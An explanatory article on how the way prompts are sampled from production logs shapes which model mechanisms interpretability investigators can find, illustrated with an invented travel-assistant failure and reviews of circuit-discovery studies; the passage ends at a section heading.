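# Sampling production logs to build prompt sets for diagnosing AI model failures

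## What is an incident prompt set, and how is it used?

A company that offers a large language model to the public usually keeps some record of what users typed and what the model produced, called the production log. When the model misbehaves, investigators select conversations from the log that show the failure and cut each one at the point where the model must respond. These shortened conversations make up an *incident prompt set*. Investigators run them through the model again while they examine its internal computation. This examination is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

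Investigators can't find a cause that operates only in conversations they didn't select, however good their tools are. The way they select conversations (at random, by category, from complaints, with automated filters, or because a case caught someone's attention) therefore helps determine which causes they can find. Few public reports describe both how the logs were sampled and the internal analysis that followed, and an invented example is the easiest way to see how one leads to the other.

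### From a complaint to twenty prompts

Suppose a developer runs a travel assistant that people use through the developer's own chat app and through the apps of hotel chains and airlines that rent the model. The assistant can cancel a booking by calling a tool, which means outputting a structured command that other software carries out. A user complains that the hotel charged her even though the assistant wrote "Your booking is cancelled", and the log shows no tool call.

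This case is invented, so we know the failure has two causes. In the chat app, it happens when the user has already cancelled something else in the same conversation, and the model repeats the earlier confirmation without calling the tool again (a *copying* failure). In the partner apps, it happens when a partner never connected the cancellation tool but wrote a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions placed before the conversation, that includes an order to confirm every request politely (a *missing-tool* failure). In one month, the assistant handles 10 million conversations, 7.6 million in the chat app and 2.4 million in partner apps. Copying causes 1,200 false cancellations and the missing tool causes 800, so the failure's prevalence, its share of all traffic, is one in 5,000.

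The first losses occur at storage. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record generated by the use of an AI system: user messages, model responses, tool calls and their results, and metadata such as timestamps. Many systems keep only the metadata. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, recommends leaving out instructions, inputs and outputs unless someone opts in, because the content is sensitive, bulky and sometimes regulated. If the developer stores all the chat-app text but only a quarter of the partner text, the log contains all 1,200 copying failures but only 200 of the missing-tool failures.

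Opt-outs, deletions and access rules also limit which logged conversations investigators can use. The conversations they can draw from are called the *sampling frame*. Suppose the frame holds 5.7 million chat-app conversations with 900 copying failures, and 300,000 partner conversations with 100 missing-tool failures. Even before anyone chooses a prompt, the missing tool's share of failures has fallen from two in five in the traffic to one in ten in the frame.

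The investigators can't read six million conversations, so they look for ones that have been flagged by a user report, a moderation filter or an automated judge (often a second language model with grading instructions). Here they use user reports. Of 150 reports about cancellations, 60 concern real failures. Of these, 57 come from the chat app and only three from partner apps, because a hotel's guests mostly complain to the hotel. An investigator reads the 60 and keeps the 20 shortest and clearest, of which 19 are copying failures and one is a missing-tool failure.

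Investigators then choose where to cut each conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They built it to forecast how an unreleased model would behave, but it suits diagnosis equally well. They pick user turns uniformly at random, keep the conversation up to and including each chosen turn, and generate a new reply. A conversation with forty user turns has forty chances of contributing a prompt if investigators sample turns, but only one if they sample conversations.

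### What the tools need as input

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and its internal state depends on all the preceding tokens. To reproduce that state, investigators need the exact token sequence: the system prompt, every earlier turn, the definitions of the available tools, and whatever the tools returned. A readable transcript is usually not enough. OpenTelemetry recommends against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large, makes tool arguments and results optional, and allows operators to truncate long messages. A log that follows this guidance can look complete to a reader but be unusable for replay.

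Agent sessions, in which a model works through a task by calling tools in a loop, are harder to rebuild. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes loops that run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents or parallel branches, and warns that assembling an accurate picture is not trivial. That warning concerns benchmark runs, where researchers control the setup. In production, conditions outside the session have usually changed as well. For example, a booking the assistant looked up last month may no longer exist.

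When the travel investigators replay their 20 prompts, 16 of the 19 copying failures reappear. The failure in the one partner conversation does not, because the stored text lacks the partner's system prompt, and without it the model correctly answers that it cannot cancel bookings. The investigators discard the case as a fluke. Discarding prompts that fail to reproduce is usually sensible, but here it removes the last trace of a cause behind 800 failures a month. Williams and colleagues use a partial safeguard. They replay prompts through the same model that originally answered them and compare the resulting failure rate with the live one. A gap between the two points to a fault in the replay setup.

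Next, investigators have to express the failure as a number. At each step, a language model assigns every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a common measure is the difference between two logits. For the false cancellation, that could be the score of the token that begins "Your booking is cancelled" minus the score of the token that begins a tool call. This works well when the failure depends on one token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that most current methods for tracing a computation explain a single token, and that behaviour spread over a long reply remains hard to summarise. If the model apologises first and makes its false claim in the second sentence, investigators have to append the start of the reply, up to the deciding word, to the prompt before measuring.

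Most methods also need a *comparison prompt*, on which the failure does not occur. The closer it is to the failing prompt, the more precisely the contrast isolates a cause. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" leads investigators to the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while comparing it with its Italian translation leads them to the parts that track the text's language. For a copying failure, a natural comparison is the same conversation with the earlier, genuine cancellation removed, though choosing that edit already involves a guess about the cause.

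### Looking inside the model

A model consists of many components arranged in layers. *Attention heads* move information from one position in the text to another, and *MLPs* transform the information at each position. A component's *activations* are the numbers it outputs on a particular run. A *mechanism* is the internal computation, or the part of it, that produces the behaviour under study.

The bluntest way to look for one is *ablation*. Investigators overwrite a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over some dataset, and check whether the failure goes away. This can break the model for reasons that have nothing to do with the failure. *Activation patching* is more selective, because the replacement values come from another real prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), an explanation for non-experts, lays it out as three runs of the model: one on the source prompt, one on a minimally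 different target prompt, and a third on the target prompt with one activation swapped in from the source run. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing the activations of a set of components $S$ on prompt $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is the chosen measure of the failure and $\tilde h_S$ stands for the substituted activations. A large value means that the failure depended on what $S$ was computing.

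The direction of the swap determines what the test shows. If investigators copy an activation from the failing run into the comparison run and the failure appears, that activation was sufficient to produce it there. If they copy from the comparison run into the failing run and the failure disappears, the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. When either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, knocking out just one changes nothing, so testing components one at a time for necessity misses both. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results are also sensitive to methodological details.

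Patching every component in turn is slow in a large model, so investigators often estimate the effect instead. They multiply the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts by the gradient of $M$, which is how fast $M$ changes as that activation changes slightly. The product is one kind of *attribution score*, a number estimating how much a component or connection contributed to the output. Two forward runs and one backward run yield scores for every connection at once. These scores are less accurate than patching because a linear approximation can miss interactions between components.

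To explain a failure in general rather than a single instance, investigators average each component's scores over the prompt set, so the result depends on which conversations are in the set. Suppose a component has an effect of 1 on missing-tool failures and 0 on copying failures. Its average score is 0.4 over all the false cancellations in the month's traffic, 0.1 over those in the sampling frame, and exactly 0 over the 16 prompts that survived replay. Any procedure that uses those 16 prompts and discards low-scoring components will discard this one.

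The components and connections that remain after the discarding form a *circuit*, a subgraph of the model that is supposed to account for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues separate task-level circuits, which describe a behaviour across a dataset of examples, from query-level circuits, which describe what happened on one prompt. Investigators check a circuit's *faithfulness* by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. If they check only on the prompts that produced the circuit, they can't infer from a high score whether the circuit accounts for the behaviour in other conversations. To find out, they need a *transfer test*, in which they try a mechanism found on one group of prompts on another group.

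A model's components are hard to use as units of explanation, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers can train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They call these entries *features* and label each one by reading the passages on which it is most active. For example, a feature might respond to announcements that an action is complete. A circuit built from features is easier to understand than one built from attention heads, provided the dictionary captures what the model is computing.

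The travel investigators find that a few attention heads carry the earlier confirmation forward to the point where the new reply begins, and that swapping these heads' activations removes the false claim. This explanation is correct for the copying failures. After the developer retrains the model, complaints from the chat app stop, but partner apps still produce 800 false cancellations a month. Heimersheim and Nanda note more generally that patching results hold for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them, and not necessarily for other prompts.

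### Random, stratified and hand-picked samples

The investigator who kept the 20 clearest reports was *hand-picking*, which means choosing cases because they are striking, severe or easy to understand. Statistics Canada's guidelines, *Sample design*, describe such subjective selection as quick, cheap and useful for preliminary studies. But generalising from such a sample requires assuming that it is representative, and the agency calls that assumption "often false".

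The alternative is probability sampling, which selects conversations at random and gives each one a known, positive *inclusion probability*, the chance that it ends up in the prompt set. Its most basic form is *simple random sampling*, which gives every conversation in the frame the same chance. Suppose the travel developer can run an automated judge on only 300,000 of the six million conversations, one in 20, and that the judge makes no mistakes. On average, the sample will contain 45 copying failures and five missing-tool failures.

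In *stratified sampling*, investigators divide the frame into groups, called strata, and draw from each separately. Statistics Canada's introductory text *3.2 Sampling* recommends the method for getting enough cases from small subgroups, and notes that the dividing variable must be known for every unit before the draw. Product, language and system prompt can be known in advance, but the cause of a failure can't, because the investigation is meant to find it. If the developer splits the same 300,000 checks evenly between chat-app and partner conversations, it can expect to find about 24 copying failures and 50 missing-tool failures.

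Both designs run an easy check before a more demanding one. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling, in which they collect basic information on a large sample and then study a subsample closely. This suits internal analysis of a model well because running a judge over a conversation takes far less work than tracing a circuit on it.

### Three aims, three samples

To estimate how common a failure is, investigators need to know each conversation's probability of being sampled. In the stratified draw, each chat-app conversation had a 1 in 38 chance and each partner conversation a 1 in 2 chance, so investigators count every copying failure 38 times and every missing-tool failure twice. The total comes to about 1,000, the true number in the frame. Weighting cannot recover the 1,000 failures outside the frame, because they had no chance of being sampled. The frame's failure rate of 1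 in 6,000 is close to the real rate of 1 in 5,000, even though its mix of causes is badly off, so a sample can give a reasonable prevalence estimate and still be unsuitable for finding mechanisms.

Finding mechanisms requires enough examples of each cause, and the proportions hardly matter. Fifty missing-tool failures are more useful than five, even if they overstate that cause's share of the frame. Software engineers have long separated finding faults from estimating how often a program will fail. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish debug testing, which probes a program for defects, from operational testing, which feeds it the same distribution of inputs that it will meet in use. Debug testing may be the better way to find bugs, but it can waste effort on failures that almost never occur in operation, and it gives no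 sound estimate of reliability. They add that two teams debugging the same program may identify different sets of faults, because what counts as "the fault" depends on which failures each team saw and what it changed to fix them. Their argument concerns ordinary programs, but if it also applies to language models, it suggests that two teams with different prompt sets could each report a genuine mechanism and still disagree.

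To check a fix, investigators need failing conversations that were not used in the diagnosis, because the retrained model will probably do well on the 16 prompts that guided the retraining. They also need ordinary conversations in which nothing was wrong. Frankl and colleagues observe that a change may introduce new failures, although testers tend to assume it won't. For example, a travel assistant trained to stop copying old confirmations might start calling the cancellation tool whenever a user mentions a past cancellation, and a set made up entirely of old failures could easily miss that. To compare failure rates before and after the fix, investigators also need to grade conversations the same way both times. Williams and colleagues freeze their grading instructions before a model's release and run the same procedure on live traffic afterwards.

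## Does the choice of prompts change which mechanism is found?

The travel investigators didn't find the missing-tool failure because none of their 16 usable prompts showed it. The effect of prompt choice is less obvious when a prompt set contains two causes, or when two teams study the same failure with differently worded prompts. Several groups have tested this on artificial tasks, mostly in 2026. Some prompt changes make the model use a different mechanism, while others only change which connections the search happens to keep. It is hard to tell which has happened from the circuits alone.

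### How many prompts become one circuit

Automated circuit discovery starts from a set of $n$ prompts, each paired with a comparison prompt. For every connection $e$ in the model and every prompt $x_i$, it computes an attribution score $s(e;x_i)$, then averages over the set:

$$\bar s(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e;x_i).$$

Researchers then rank the connections by average score and add them to the circuit, highest first, until it reproduces enough of the model's behaviour on held-out prompts, usually at least 80%. Some instead keep a fixed share of the connections, such as the top 5%.

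The scoring step has several versions. Edge activation patching disables each connection in turn and measures the effect. This is feasible for the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, but not for the roughly one million in a model with eight billion parameters. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient estimate described earlier. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which handles nonlinear effects better.

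Whichever version investigators use, they get a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the procedure has no step for checking whether the model handles all the prompts the same way, and no means of returning more than one circuit if it doesn't. Suppose a share $p$ of the prompts fail through mechanism A and the rest through mechanism B. The average is then

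$$\bar s(e) = p\,\bar s_A(e) + (1-p)\,\bar s_B(e).$$

Averaging multiplies the score of a connection that matters only to A by $p$. If the result is still above the cutoff, the circuit includes the connection alongside B's. If it isn't, the connection is left out and the circuit no longer shows A. Scores can also cancel out. A connection that makes the travel assistant more likely to say "Your booking is cancelled" in one group of prompts and less likely in the other may average out near zero, although it matters in both. Because the procedure averages raw scores, prompts with large effects count for more, so a group's influence on the circuit can differ from its share of the prompts.

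The usual check on the finished circuit is faithfulness, which Rai and colleagues define as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit disabled, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit disabled as well. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −1 for the fully disabled model and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is $(3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$. The score is above 1 when the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full model's, and below 0 when it is smaller than the fully disabled model's.

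This faithfulness check also averages over prompts. In the travel developer's sampling frame, one false cancellation in ten came from the missing tool. If the effects are equally strong on every prompt, a circuit that fully reproduces the copying failures but none of the missing-tool failures has a faithfulness of 90% on a representative set. That passes the usual 80% threshold, so a researcher could stop searching before finding the rarer cause.

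### What happens when a set contains two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed mechanisms to see how this would affect the results of the standard procedure. They used four tasks common in interpretability research. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains. The other two tasks are addition and continuing a repeated sequence of words. They tested GPT-2 Small and two mid-sized chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

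For each pair of tasks, they ran circuit discovery on 600 prompts from one task, 600 from the other, and 600 drawn half from each. They kept the top 5% of connections every time and tested each circuit on 200 held-out prompts per task. With EAP-IG on Llama, addition and entity binding gave these results:

| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
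| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are almost useless on each other's task, so the model evidently uses different computations for the two. The mixed prompt set yields one circuit that does well on both. Of its connections, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. An investigator who had only the circuit diagram and its faithfulness scores couldn't tell that it combines two mechanisms. The same thing happens in GPT-2 with IOI and sequence completion, where the sequence circuit scores −0.47 on IOI and the mixed circuit scores 0.63 on both tasks.

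The circuit's size probably partly explains this. Five per cent of about a million connections is some 50,000, which is easily enough for two mechanisms. With a tighter limit, more mechanisms would have to compete for places in the circuit.

Mixing prompts from two tasks in equal shares doesn't guarantee a circuit that merges both mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues replaced EAP-IG with the cruder EAP, the circuit from an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it missed the entity-binding mechanism. They report a second exception with EAP, also on Llama, but there the two single-task circuits already worked partly on each other's task, so there was little to merge.

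Prompts from a log will rarely split evenly between causes, so the paper's appendix on unequal mixtures is the closest match to a real incident. Rai and colleagues varied one task's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the total at 600 prompts, and compared each mixed circuit with one built for that task alone. On GPT-2, when the set had no IOI prompts, the circuit's IOI faithfulness was −0.75 times that of the dedicated circuit. The ratio rose to 0.88 at a 30% share, and the mixed circuit matched the dedicated one at 40%. On Llama with EAP-IG, the mixed circuits were about as faithful as the dedicated ones for both tasks across the mixed sets. In all 172 combinations of task pair, mixture and set-up, the connections belonging to only one task made up at least 2.8% of the mixed circuit for each of the two tasks.

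So averaging can preserve a minority mechanism quite well, at least when it accounts for a tenth of the prompts. The experiment tested no smaller share, and a tenth was still 60 of its 600 prompts. By the averaging formula, a connection used only by a mechanism behind 1% of the prompts must score 100 times the cutoff on those prompts to be kept. A small sample may also contain no examples of the cause. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism used in few examples.

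### Does one kind of failure have one mechanism?

Someone diagnosing an incident is more likely to group prompts that only seem to show the same thing than to mix sums with box puzzles. To study that case, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the complexity, phrasing or kind of words without changing the task. For example, they replaced "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y", or asked about the eighth box in a list instead of the first. They then ran transfer tests between variants that differed in only one respect.

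A transfer test needs a circuit from each group. Call the circuits $C_i$ and $C_j$, and the second group's test prompts $D_j$. The shortfall when the first circuit stands in for the second is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j,D_j) - f(C_i,D_j).$$

Both terms use the same test prompts because some prompts are hard to account for with any small circuit. Comparing a circuit's score on its own variant's prompts with its score on the other variant's prompts would confuse that difficulty with a change of mechanism. To estimate how large a shortfall could arise by chance, Rai and colleagues redrew the test prompts 2,000 times in pairs and took the 95th percentile of the difference between the two scores. This noise floor had a median of 5.6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded the noise floor for both variants.

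Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only, and 7 in neither. Failure in both directions is the best evidence of separate mechanisms, since neither circuit can replace the other. Transfer in one direction is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. Four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions were in IOI, and three of those four came from swapping names for letters, one on each model. The other three pairs were in entity binding, and all involved questions about the last box in a list of eight.

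Some of these failures are large. On Qwen, a circuit built from questions about the third box had a faithfulness of 0.39 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the native circuit. Other failures are marginal. Using the eighth-box circuit on questions about the fourth box lowered faithfulness by 5.9 points, just above the noise floor of 5.3. That floor is also somewhat too low, because it includes the variation from redrawing the test prompts but not from rediscovering the circuit on fresh prompts.

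The one-way results matter in practice because an investigator may happen to collect questions about only one box. On Qwen, the circuit for the first box scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, but the circuit for the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first, higher than the first box's own circuit (0.80). An investigator with only last-box questions would therefore find a circuit that covered both cases. With only first-box questions, the investigator would find a circuit that did poorly on the last box and would have no test that revealed the problem.

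### Prompt families

Another way to look for several mechanisms is to trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts, as Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) do in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They start from the answer and work backwards through the attention heads. At each head, they look for a small set of incoming signals without which the head would no longer attend to the same token. They then measure how much the circuits differ and group similar ones.

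They applied this to 3,000 IOI prompts, built from 15 wordings and two name orders with 100 examples of each combination. In all three models they studied, the prompts fell into groups with similar circuits, which they call *prompt families*, rather than all sharing one circuit. They summarise each family by its most typical circuit. In GPT-2 Small, the families split by whether "Mary" or "John" came first. In Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, the wording mattered more, enough to separate prompts about people "working at" a place from prompts about people "commuting to" it. Google's Gemma-2 2B showed only weak versions of either pattern.

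*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) described subtle differences between the circuits for the two name orders in IOI, and noted that researchers had studied the task for years without separating the orders. Franco and colleagues explain one such difference in GPT-2, where the same attention head moves the correct name to the end of the sentence in both orders. When the correct name comes second, the head finds it through a feature that they label "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, that feature doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of important heads would include this head for both orders, so it would not show the difference.

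Franco and colleagues don't test whether circuits transfer between families, but Rai and colleagues report results for the same two name orders in GPT-2. On prompts where the wrong name comes first, the circuit from the opposite order has a faithfulness of 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the native circuit. On prompts with the opposite order, the transferred circuit scores 0.55 and the native one 0.59. Transferring a circuit between these families therefore lowers faithfulness, but mostly in one direction.

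This complicates stratifying a sample by product or language. Franco and colleagues also tried IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on a multilingual model, mGPT. The prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. Name order therefore mattered more than language, the obvious stratum, but no production log has a field for it. The differences between GPT-2 and Pythia also suggest that strata that work for one model may not suit its replacement, though nobody has tested this on deployed systems.

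### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

The choice of prompts matters because a connection's score varies considerably from prompt to prompt, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) show in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a connection's importance as an unknown average over all the prompts that could show a behaviour, and a discovered circuit as an estimate based on a finite sample of those prompts. Such an estimate should come with an error margin, which circuit studies seldom report.

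To separate real variation from approximation error, they computed exact patching effects for every connection on every IOI prompt in GPT-2 Small. Even these exact scores varied widely between prompts of the same type. They also resampled the prompt set 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole discovery procedure each time, using IOI and two other simple tasks on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. The gradient approximations made the scores noisier, and the cutoff added to the instability because a slight change in a connection's average score can move it in or out of the circuit.

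A mixture of mechanisms would produce some of this variation on its own. If mechanisms A and B give a connection average scores of $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the variance of its score across prompts is

$$p\,\sigma_A^2 + (1-p)\,\sigma_B^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2,$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within each group. For the travel developer's sampling frame, where a connection used only in missing-tool failures averaged 0.1, the last term is 0.09. With 20 randomly drawn prompts, that average has a standard error of about 0.07, even if all the prompts within each group behave identically. Whether such a connection makes the cut depends heavily on luck.

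This arithmetic is consistent with Franco and colleagues' suggestion that prompt families account for part of the instability in circuit discovery, although no one has measured how large a part. It also implies that collecting more prompts will make the average more precise, but if the prompts trigger two mechanisms, the average will still combine both.

### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that two prompt sets can give different circuits even when the mechanism is the same. They used a copying task in which the model sees five words, then a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They kept this rule fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control set that mirrored natural frequencies.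 They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three fresh samples for each condition.

Their discovery method, ACDC, tests connections one by one and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. The resulting circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, and in all but the smallest model, rarer words gave larger circuits. By the standards of much earlier work, this would have counted as a finding about how models process rare words.

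The researchers then checked what the supposedly specialised parts did. They began with the connections common to all five conditions, added those selected for only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The added connections helped the other bands nearly as much as the band they were selected for, with 81% of the gain in the smallest model and 97% in the largest. Connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. Swapping the model's internal state between bands also made almost no difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute.

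Even when the band stayed the same, only 21–27% of connections in the largest model turned up in all three runs, yet a circuit from one sample worked almost perfectly on prompts from another. The proposed explanation is redundancy. If information can take several equivalent routes, ACDC has to leave some of them out, and tiny differences in the data decide which. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a similar result across other discovery methods, with several good circuits for one task that have little in common.

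A negative result like this could also mean that the test cannot detect differences. To rule that out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known solutions. The opening token determined whether the model should look up the answer in the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, direct ablation confirmed that looking up the answer in the prompt depended on attention heads and using the memorised table depended on MLPs. The researchers ran the same discovery and transfer procedure on these six. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between samples, but across rules the additional connections gave no benefit (transfer efficiency was −0.06, where 1 means fully interchangeable). The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in models this small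 and with rules this distinct.

### When the findings conflict

Phantom specialization is compatible with the evidence for several mechanisms within a task, because the experiments changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the rule and the template fixed and varied only word frequency. Rai and colleagues changed which item the model had to find, the number of items, or the kind of label on them, and Franco and colleagues changed the order of the names. A model could copy rare and common words in the same way and still locate the first and last items of a list in different ways.

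Low overlap between two circuits seems to be a poor guide to whether they are separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues offer it as supporting evidence, measuring overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The median was 0.45 for pairs in which each circuit failed on the other's prompts and about 0.55 for the rest. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found average overlaps as low as 0.37 between circuits that did the same job. Rai and colleagues' own tables include a similar case. On Llama, the circuits for sums written in symbols and sums written in words have an overlap of only 0.35, yet neither loses more than about three points of faithfulness on the other's prompts. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms than any measure of overlap.

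The 86 one-way transfers are harder to explain. Bayat Makou and colleagues also saw a one-way pattern. In their largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands had only 72% on rare words. They attribute this to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits kept more connections. That can't explain Rai and colleagues' results, where every circuit had the same number of connections. Whatever the cause, a 20-point gap is a problem for an investigator, because a circuit found on common words that fails on a fifth more of the rare ones is an incomplete account of the behaviour, even if the model uses a single mechanism throughout.

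A circuit can also transfer between tasks that use different mechanisms. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding works on both tasks because it contains both mechanisms, so a transfer test is informative only when the circuits come from separate groups of prompts. Even then, two computations may share the same connections. The attention head that Franco and colleagues studied receives different signals for the two name orders, and a test that keeps or removes whole connections can't detect a change in the signals they carry. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for specialization at the level of these signals.

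### Sorting the prompts before averaging

Transfer tests require investigators to decide which groups to compare, but they may not know which to choose when a failure is new. Rai and colleagues propose using attribution scores to form the groups. For each prompt, they list the score of every connection and mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total. They compress each list to 20 numbers and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm. Then they run ordinary circuit discovery on each cluster. The only change to the usual procedure is that they sort the prompts before averaging, which would remove the differences between them.

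Clustering worked very well when the set mixed whole tasks. Every cluster on all three models contained prompts from a single task, although the algorithm never saw the task labels. Within a task, clustering also did well on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. The circuits were less convincing, because although four of the seven pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different variants and a fifth did so less clearly, random splits of the same prompts also showed a boundary in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, clustering was not consistently better than splitting at random.

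Two things would make the method harder to use on an incident. First, in the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters themselves, because the automatic rule typically found ten where there were two or three variants. Investigators facing an unexplained failure don't know how many causes it has. Second, the clusters reflect differences in which connections score highly, and these can arise without any difference in mechanism, a problem called phantom specialization. Rai and colleagues therefore treat clusters as hypotheses to check with further tests. The travel investigators could have done the same if a few missing-tool prompts had survived replay. A small cluster made up mostly of partner conversations would have been a good reason to look again.

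### From templates to incident logs

None of these experiments used production logs, so applying their results to incident prompt sets is an inference. The largest model had eight billion parameters. The prompts came from short templates with one-token answers, and the comparison prompts had the same number of tokens as the originals, which is seldom possible with real conversations. The discovery sets had hundreds of prompts, whereas the travel investigators had 16.

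The experiments also concern things that models do correctly. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, and Rai and colleagues left out tasks on which a model was too inaccurate. The mechanisms behind failures could be simpler or more varied. Earlier work cited by Rai and colleagues found several competing mechanisms behind one kind of failure, errors in balancing parentheses in code.

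Circuits may be even harder to compare in larger models. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the share of connections common to every condition and sample fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest, though the circuits still did the same job. If that trend continues in the much larger models that companies deploy, two teams drawing different samples from the same log should expect different circuits even when they have found the same mechanism.

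## How many prompts does it take to catch a rare mechanism?

User reports about the travel assistant included 60 real false cancellations, and the missing tool caused three of them (5%). The investigator kept only the clearest cases. Random sampling would have given the missing-tool cases a fairer chance of being selected, but a small random set can still easily miss a mechanism this rare. If each failure has a single mechanism, basic probability gives the odds of that happening. The formulas come from survey and medical statistics, so applying them to the inside of a model is an inference.

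Suppose a mechanism causes a share $p$ of all failures, and investigators draw $n$ failures at random from a large pool. Each draw misses the mechanism with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$ is 5%, ten random failures contain no example 60% of the time, and twenty contain none 36% of the time. To get the chance of a complete miss down to 5%, investigators need

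$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

failures. The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. For a 5% mechanism the exact answer is 59.

One example is seldom enough. It may not reproduce on replay, and even if it does, investigators can't tell which parts of its circuit belong to the mechanism and which are specific to that conversation. If the mechanism accounts for 5% of failures, they need to sample about 310 failures for a 95% chance of getting at least ten examples. A sample of 200 would contain ten on average, but would contain fewer than ten about 45% of the time.

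Investigators also have to find the failures. If 0.1% of conversations fail, they must check about 1,000 for each failure they want. The table assumes random draws and a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Mechanism's share of failures | Chance that ten failures contain none | Failures for a 95% chance of one example | Failures for a 95% chance of ten | Conversations to check for one | Conversations to check for ten |
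|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 | about 75 | 15,000 | 79,000 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | about 155 | 30,000 | 157,000 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | about 310 | 60,000 | 314,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | about 1,570 | 300,000 | 1.57 million |

In the travel developer's sampling frame, the missing tool caused one failure per 60,000 conversations. A random check of 300,000 conversations would almost certainly have caught at least one of these failures, but would have had only about a 3% chance of catching ten or more.

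In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri point out that a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs will rarely come up in testing but will almost inevitably appear after release. At that rate, the travel assistant would show the behaviour about ten times a month, and a random check of 300,000 conversations would miss it 74% of the time. Pernice and Aranguri's method uses a less safety-trained variant of the model to predict how often such behaviour occurs, but it doesn't supply the real conversations that a diagnosis needs.

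### What an empty sample rules out

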